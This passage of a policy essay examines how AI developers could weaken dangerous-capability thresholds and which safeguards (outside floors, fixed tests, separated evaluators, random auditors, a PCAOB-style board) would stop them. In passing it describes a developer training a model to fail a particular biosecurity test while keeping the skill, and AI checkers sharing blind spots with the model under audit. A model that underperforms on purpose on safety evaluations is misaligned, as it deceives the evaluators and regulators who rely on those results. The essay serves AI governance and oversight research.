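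A company's support for a rule doesn't reveal its motive either. Large American textile companies stopped asking for changes to federal limits on cotton dust after meeting them. The economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred in 1992 that the companies valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limits could have lasted because laws are hard to change or because the public liked them.

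The details of a proposal are more informative. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois law, which requires audits only of developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a startup wouldn't bear the cost until it grew that large. Amodei has also asked for the government to have the power to block model releases, including Anthropic's. Neither fact proves good motives, but both fit poorly with a plan aimed mainly at startups.

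A badly designed standard can be expensive for small developers and still require little of large ones. For example, a standard might require every developer to spend $10 million a year on documents and certified audits, and to add safeguards once a model solves 80 of 100 hacking tasks.

| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $60 million | $20 billion |
| Cost of compliance as a share of revenue | 17% | 0.05% |
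| Tasks its best model solves | 20 | 60 |
| Extra safeguards if the threshold is 80 | No | No |
| Extra safeguards if the threshold is 50 | No | Yes |

If the threshold is 80, the small developer may go out of business even though its model is less dangerous, while the large developer changes only its paperwork. Lowering the threshold to 50 would make the large developer add safeguards without raising the small developer's costs. Charging for audits in proportion to revenue would help the small developer without weakening the threshold.

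## Safeguards that keep a threshold independent

A limit of 50 hacking tasks binds a large developer only while the developer cannot get the limit raised to 80, the tasks changed or the duty postponed. Seven safeguards could make such changes harder to obtain. Most protect only some of the five points at which a threshold can be changed (scope, measure, value, finding and consequence), so the main choice is how to combine them.

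### One limit and five attempts to move it

Suppose a developer must guard a model more closely once it can give real help with a dangerous biological task. Evaluators test this with a harmless laboratory exercise that needs similar skills. They score how much of the exercise inexperienced volunteers complete with the model's help, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the score is 40 or higher, the developer must add filters and protection against theft before release. An evaluator with 20 working days and a full set of tools measures a score of 46, plus or minus seven points.

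If the developer controls the rules, it has five ways to avoid the duty.

| Point | What the developer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Exempts "research previews" and gives the model that name | Nobody has to test it |
| Measure | Cuts the evaluator's time from 20 days to 4 | The score falls to 37 |
| Value | Raises the limit from 40 to 50 | A score of 46 passes |
| Finding | Persuades the evaluator that the true score could be 39 | "Not shown to have crossed" |
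| Consequence | Gives itself 90 days after release to add the safeguards | The model goes out unguarded |

Any one of these is enough, and the developer will presumably choose whichever attracts the least attention.

### A floor set outside the developer

Under a floor of 40, the developer could adopt a stricter limit of 30 but not a looser one of 50, because a higher score here means more danger. A floor that sets only this number doesn't block the exemption or the grace period. It blocks those too if the outside body also specifies which models the rule covers and when the safeguards must be in place.

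The best precedent is the output floor in bank capital rules. Banks and governments argued over its level and start date, and an AI floor would face the same pressure. But a developer would have to persuade a public body, which is harder than persuading its own chief executive.

Companies may also treat the minimum as a target. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, warn that when compliance costs money, a numerical limit creates pressure to get as close to it as possible. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model this behaviour mathematically. In their model, an AI supplier has to reach a minimum level of auditability, meaning how easily others can check its system, before customers will buy. The supplier meets this requirement exactly. It decides separately how much to spend on reducing harm, and spends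 only as much as the expected penalties justify.

In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the supplier does nothing. When customers find it hard to switch suppliers and nobody has independent audit rights, the supplier reduces the chance only to 37%. Easier switching brings it down to 27%, and adding independent audit rights brings it to zero. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the percentages are not predictions about real companies. The example does show why a regulator should set a minimum for the protection it wants. If a rule instead requires a certain amount of documentation, the supplier may produce exactly that amount and add little safety.

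### A test fixed together with the number

To protect the measure, the outside body has to specify both the limit of 40 and the test conditions: the tools, the 20 days, the number of attempts and how evaluators combine the results. The diesel and cigarette cases strongly support this safeguard, since in both the legal figure stayed the same while permitted emissions rose or the test missed most emissions.

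Publishing the whole test can also make its results unreliable. Manheim and colleagues point out that test material can leak into a model's training data, and that even without such training, a company that has seen the questions can distort a benchmark. They cite OpenAI's undisclosed access to the questions and many of the answers in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. A developer wants a low score on the biological test, unlike on a mathematics test, and could train the model to fail the particular exercise while the underlying skill remained. The outside body should therefore publish the conditions but keep some of the exercises secret and replace them regularly.

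### Separate people to write, measure and decide

An organisation that sets the limit, runs the test and announces the result can avoid an awkward finding by adjusting any of the three. Separating these roles mainly protects the finding. A standard-setter sets the limit, an evaluator reports a result with its margin of error, such as 46 plus or minus 7, and a third body decides whether the model has crossed the limit.

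The decision-maker also needs a rule for uncertain results, written before anyone knows the score. If the rule is based on the central estimate, 46 crosses the limit. If it gives the developer the benefit of the doubt, it is based on the lower end of the range, and 39 does not cross. A cautious rule would be based on the upper end, so even a measurement of 34 would trigger the safeguards. Without a rule, the decision-maker can choose whichever reading suits them.

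An evaluator's independence can exist only on paper. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over its infrastructure, such as computing power, data, funding and access to the models. They studied 12 AI evaluation projects in Africa and three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes. Evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure never had more than partial independence. In a 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running the models.

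These cases are only indirect evidence about developers, because they mostly concern the gap between rich and poor institutions. But the same problem would arise if the developer's engineers ran the biological test on the company's own computers. Even an evaluator who had written every task could not be sure that the model had the full set of tools.

### Auditors whom the developer neither chooses nor pays

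Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common pool of fees removes their reason to please the developer. This protects the finding. It also helps protect the measure, because an evaluator with no contract to lose can refuse to sign a report after only four days. The evidence for these safeguards is unusually good, since a package including both changes cut false reports of compliance by 80% in the Gujarat experiment.

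Assigning evaluators by lottery depends on having enough qualified ones. If only three organisations can run the biological test, and two of them have helped the developer design its filters, only one is eligible. Whoever controls the pool could also influence the results by paying too little for a thorough test. The developer still controls access to the model unless the law gives the assigned evaluator a right of access.

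### Amendments that have to wait, and reasons in public

Another safeguard lets the developer change its own rules but applies a looser rule only to models that nobody has tested yet. This covers changes to the scope, measure, value and consequence, but not a biased reading of the result. It would have prevented the manoeuvre in the earlier example, where a framework was weakened in March and audited in April.

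The rules have to freeze early. Suppose the developer's limit is 40. It gets a score of 46 in a private trial on 10 May, raises the limit to 50 on 20 May and invites the official evaluator on 1 June. The new limit applies if the rules freeze when official testing begins, but the limit stays at 40 if they freeze when training begins. Stricter amendments could still take effect at once.

The evidence for this rule is circumstantial. Anthropic revised both its security standard and its definition of automated research about a week before it had to apply them. A freeze from the start of training would have required Anthropic to judge the models under the older wording. The drawback is that this could have delayed a release over a requirement the company had good reason to drop. A freeze also only postpones a looser limit, because the limit becomes 50 once the next model begins training, unless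 a floor prevents it.

Publishing every change and the reason for it is cheaper and applies to all five points, but it works only if somebody reacts. Outsiders noticed Anthropic's revisions, New York's narrower hiring rule and the EU's diesel factor in published texts, but publicity alone did not restore the earlier rule in any of these cases.

A notice is more useful if it compares the new limit with both the original and the previous one, so that readers can see how far a series of small revisions has moved it. The developer could also list every past model whose result would change under the new rule. It would also have to publish the evidence behind any findings. Manheim and colleagues add that auditors' confidentiality agreements should be public, so that readers know what the auditors may not tell them.

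### A public body above the standard-setter

American accounting has tried the most ambitious safeguard, a public authority that can overrule whoever writes the standards and inspect the people who apply them. Until 2002, the accounting profession wrote the standards for auditing public companies through its own association. After the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The board registers accounting firms, sets auditing standards, inspects firms and disciplines those that break the rules, according to the SEC (2026), which supervises it.

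Another organisation, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules companies follow when preparing their accounts. Private firms audit the accounts, and the PCAOB inspects the firms. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the conflict of interest seen in bond ratings remains, but auditors know that an inspector may later review their work. In the biological example, a body like the PCAOB could cancel the exemption, order a full 20-day test, restore the limit of 40, reverse the finding and end the grace period, but only if it learned of each problem and was willing to act.

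Opponents nearly abolished the PCAOB in 2025. TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025) reports that the House Financial Services Committee approved a plan by Representative Bill Huizenga to transfer the PCAOB's work to the SEC within a year. The plan became part of a large budget bill, which the House passed on 22 May by 215 to 214. The Senate can pass such a bill by a simple majority, but only if its provisions concern the budget. Academics and former board members argued in the CFA Institute's *Letter Regarding the Byrd Rule Application to Dismantling the PCAOB* (2025) that the PCAOB plan broke this rule, because listed companies, brokers and accounting firms fund the board through fees and Congress gives it no money.

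On 19 June the Senate's parliamentarian agreed that the provision did not qualify. According to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB elimination plan flies into Byrd rule wall in Senate* (2025), the provision would then have needed 60 votes, which its supporters had almost no chance of getting. It dropped out of the bill, and the board survived because of a procedural rule about budgets. The House vote had no connection with how well the board inspected auditors.

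In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chairman of the board, Demetrios Logothetis, who had worked for 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the firms the board inspects, before retiring in 2019. The same month the SEC (2026) approved a budget of $362.1 million for the board, 9.4% less than the year before. Fee-based funding had protected the board from Congress's yearly spending decisions, but not from the SEC, which approves its budget.

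The SEC also began hiring for a new group to investigate violations of auditing standards. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) infers that the board's main enforcement role may be moving to the SEC, though the SEC has not said so. One legitimate reason for such a move is that the board must keep its investigations confidential until they end, and the SEC's chief accountant says that firms drag them out to delay disclosure.

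In June the PCAOB proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest audit firms employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, as Corso (2026) reported in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. On 2 November the SEC approved a set of amendments to the quality-control standard. Vien explains in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' quality-control systems. This could be an efficient use of inspectors, because a fault in a firm's system can spoil hundreds of audits. But in Gujarat, repeat measurements at individual plants exposed the false reports, which a review of the auditors' procedures might have missed.

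*PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported in August that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. The board remains in operation, and in November it created five new enforcement units, including one for "super intelligence", according to *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026).

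This history doesn't prove that auditors have captured the board. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, says the smaller budget reflects fiscal discipline and does not reduce the importance of the board's mission. Even abolishing the board would have left its powers with a public agency. But the history shows that an overseer can keep its legal powers while losing money, staff and independent checks, so a similar board for AI would need its budget and inspections protected as well as its existence.

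### Which safeguard stops which attempt

Applied one at a time to the biological test, the safeguards would have these effects:

| Safeguard | Exempt the model | Shorten the test | Raise the limit | Doubt the result | Delay the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor on coverage, limit and duty | Stops | – | Stops | – | Stops |
| Test fixed with the number | – | Stops | – | – | – |
| Separate writer, evaluator and decision-maker | – | – | – | Stops, with a rule for uncertainty | – |
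| Random assignment and pooled pay | – | Makes harder | – | Makes harder | – |
| Amendments only for later models | Delays | Delays | Delays | – | Delays |
| Publication with reasons | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes, if the evidence is public | Exposes |
| Public body with power to override | Can reverse | Can reverse | Can reverse | Can reverse | Can reverse |

The floor, the fixed test and a separate decision-maker together block all five attempts. The model scores 46 against a limit of 40, so the developer has to add the safeguards before release. The other four measures matter because the organisations running the first three can also come under pressure. An evaluator who depends on the developer's fees may report 38 even if nobody shortens the test, and a regulator may quietly propose a limit of 50.

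### When a fixed floor goes stale

The main objection to floors is that AI changes faster than rules, so a number that is sensible this year may be useless next year. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or steps of arithmetic. Regulators can estimate this figure before testing the model, but it measures the computation used in training rather than how dangerous the model is.

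Suppose training a model with a dangerous skill takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations this year, and better methods make training three times as efficient by next year. A developer could then produce the same skill with about 0.7 × 10²⁵ operations, below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Cheaper chips also let more companies train above the threshold, so it may cover many models that are no longer unusual. The Act, as adopted in 2024, reduces both problems by letting the Commission amend the figure and designate individual models below it. But companies that want a higher threshold can also press the Commission to raise it.

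Capability tests can become outdated even faster. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and Epoch considered the tier saturated. A 50% threshold that looked remote at launch would have been far below the leading model's score 14 months later.

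The two scores come from different sets of problems. The first used the original 50, while Astra was tested on 43 from a corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026). The update dealt with errors in 42% of problems across all FrontierMath tiers. Errors can lower scores, because if five of 50 recorded answers are wrong, a perfect solver gets 90%. Most of the rise surely reflects better models, but measuring how much would require running the older models on the corrected set. If a regulator never allowed a test to change, errors like these would stay uncorrected.

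A limit can still be strict enough after models saturate the test, since a model that scores 97 against a limit of 50 still has to carry the safeguards. But the test no longer separates a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one, and developers will call for a higher limit once every new model crosses the old one. A limit becomes outdated in a more serious way when new tools make models more dangerous without changing their scores. Manheim and colleagues give the example of AutoGPT, software that in early 2023 linked several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Earlier audits of text-only models had not tested for this.

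There are at least three ways to keep a floor current. One is scheduled review, in which the outside body must confirm or replace the limit at fixed intervals, and the existing limit applies until a new one takes effect. ARI's blueprint for federal regulation works roughly like this. The schedule prevents neglect and stops a company from requesting a revision when its model is at risk of failing. But every review gives companies a chance to lobby. Judging by the FrontierMath figures, a yearly review would be too slow for the test itself, though it might suit the limit and the duties attached to it.

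An expiry date puts more pressure on the regulator to act, because the floor disappears unless somebody renews it. It also favors anyone who wants no floor. Huizenga's plan failed because abolishing the PCAOB needed 60 votes in the Senate. If the board's mandate had been due to expire, its supporters would have needed 60 votes to renew it by ordinary legislation, so 41 senators could have ended it. A safer version would make the limit stricter when the date arrives, for example by lowering it from 40 to 30, so that developers have a reason to help write the replacement.

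It makes more sense for audit findings to expire than for thresholds to. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit conclusion state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. If the developer connected the biological model to new laboratory software, the old score would lapse but the limit of 40 would remain.

The third approach is to state the floor as an outcome. A law might forbid the release of an unguarded model that raises inexperienced people's success at the dangerous task by more than five percentage points. That rule can stay the same as models and tests change, but someone still has to measure the outcome. If four of 50 volunteers succeed at the harmless exercise without the model and nine of another 50 succeed with it, success rises from 8% to 18%, or ten points. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from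 about −3 to +23 points, so the developer could argue that the model had no effect, and a critic could argue that it raised success by four times the limit.

A rule that specifies an outcome therefore keeps its purpose stable but leaves the company more room to influence how the outcome is measured and what the audit finds. The strongest arrangement would put the outcome in the law, have an outside body turn it into a test and a numerical threshold, and review both on a schedule. Manheim and colleagues likewise favour a mixture of lasting principles and minimum rules that a standards body can adapt.

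### Who experts think should set the threshold

In the autumn of 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts from government, business, academia and civil society how far they agreed with 98 statements (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). Of the 379 people they invited, 166 took part. A score of +2 means strong agreement and −2 strong disagreement.

| Statement | Average |
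|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | +1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | +1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within thresholds | +1.44 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | +1.08 |
| Governments and companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Companies should for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
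| Companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

The experts clearly rejected the present arrangement, in which companies write most of their own thresholds, but the survey gives less support to floors than that suggests. Its example of governments and companies setting thresholds together had governments fix the outer bounds and companies choose their own limits inside them, which is close to a floor. The experts were neutral about this arrangement and preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected.

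Respondents were also neutral (0.00) on whether a model that exceeds a risk threshold should automatically be barred from release, mainly because nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive. They did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, only 116 people finished the questionnaire, and the answers predate all safety framework revisions since October 2024.

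Manheim and colleagues would make the panel a permanent AI audit standards board. It would update the standards as models change, issue guidance on new cases and define tests that a model must pass before development or release continues. A permanent board would keep standards current better than a law that sets a fixed number, and would give regulators, auditors and companies one standard instead of many inconsistent ones.

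They concede that a board "would not, in and of itself, solve problems with regulatory capture". They leave its structure, funding and governance to a coalition that includes the AI companies, which could settle the most important questions about the board's independence before it first meets. Brundage and colleagues propose a partial solution, a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB that would oversee auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The government would give final approval to the nonprofit's standards. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning has no such outside approval.

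### Grading the audit as well as the model

Even with a sound threshold, readers need to know how closely an auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. They recommend the first as the baseline for all frontier AI. It matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly examine a particular system. The second is their near-term goal for the leading developers. At this level, auditors see more private information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. The third level is not yet feasible, and neither is the fourth, at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

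The levels protect the measure and the finding but not the threshold's value. If the limit were 50, an auditor working at the fourth level who established beyond reasonable doubt that a model scored 46 would still have to pass the model.

The evaluators' AEF-1 standard sets conditions for a single evaluation. According to Adan and colleagues, it mainly requires enough access to the model, enough computing power to repeat and vary the tests, enough time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. An evaluator who had insisted on those terms would have refused the four-day biological test. The standard cannot ensure that the developer invites the evaluator back, and Adan and colleagues argue that independence also requires the means to keep evaluating from one model to the next.

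In their September preprint *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects. The first is who controls the auditor. A company reviewing itself gets 0, a separate firm that the company pays gets 2, and an auditor appointed and paid by someone else, with enforceable rights of access, gets 3. The second is how much technology the auditor shares with the system under audit, which matters because evaluators increasingly use AI to test AI. The third is who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

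Suppose a public pool pays the biological evaluator, who has a legal right of access and so gets a 3 for control. If the evaluator checks the results with an AI agent built on the model under test, the grade for shared technology is 0, and so is the overall grade. Switching to an unrelated model could raise the shared technology grade to 2. But if the records are logs that the developer controls, the grade for evidence is only 1, and so is the overall grade.

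Adding more copies of the same checker helps very little. If *n* checkers tend to miss the same faults, with a correlation of *ρ* between any two of them, they are worth this many independent ones:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.5, five checkers are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and 100 are worth just under two. Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would find 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure depends on their assumptions, including that 90% of the misses by an AI checker from the same model family have a shared cause, so it illustrates the method and does not measure real audits.

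The scheme would expose several arrangements that companies now simply call independent. But its grades do not cover who wrote the standard. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a high grade on a badly designed audit yields only "well-attested irrelevance". An audit could earn a 3 in every respect while measuring a model against a limit that its developer had raised from 40 to 50 the week before.
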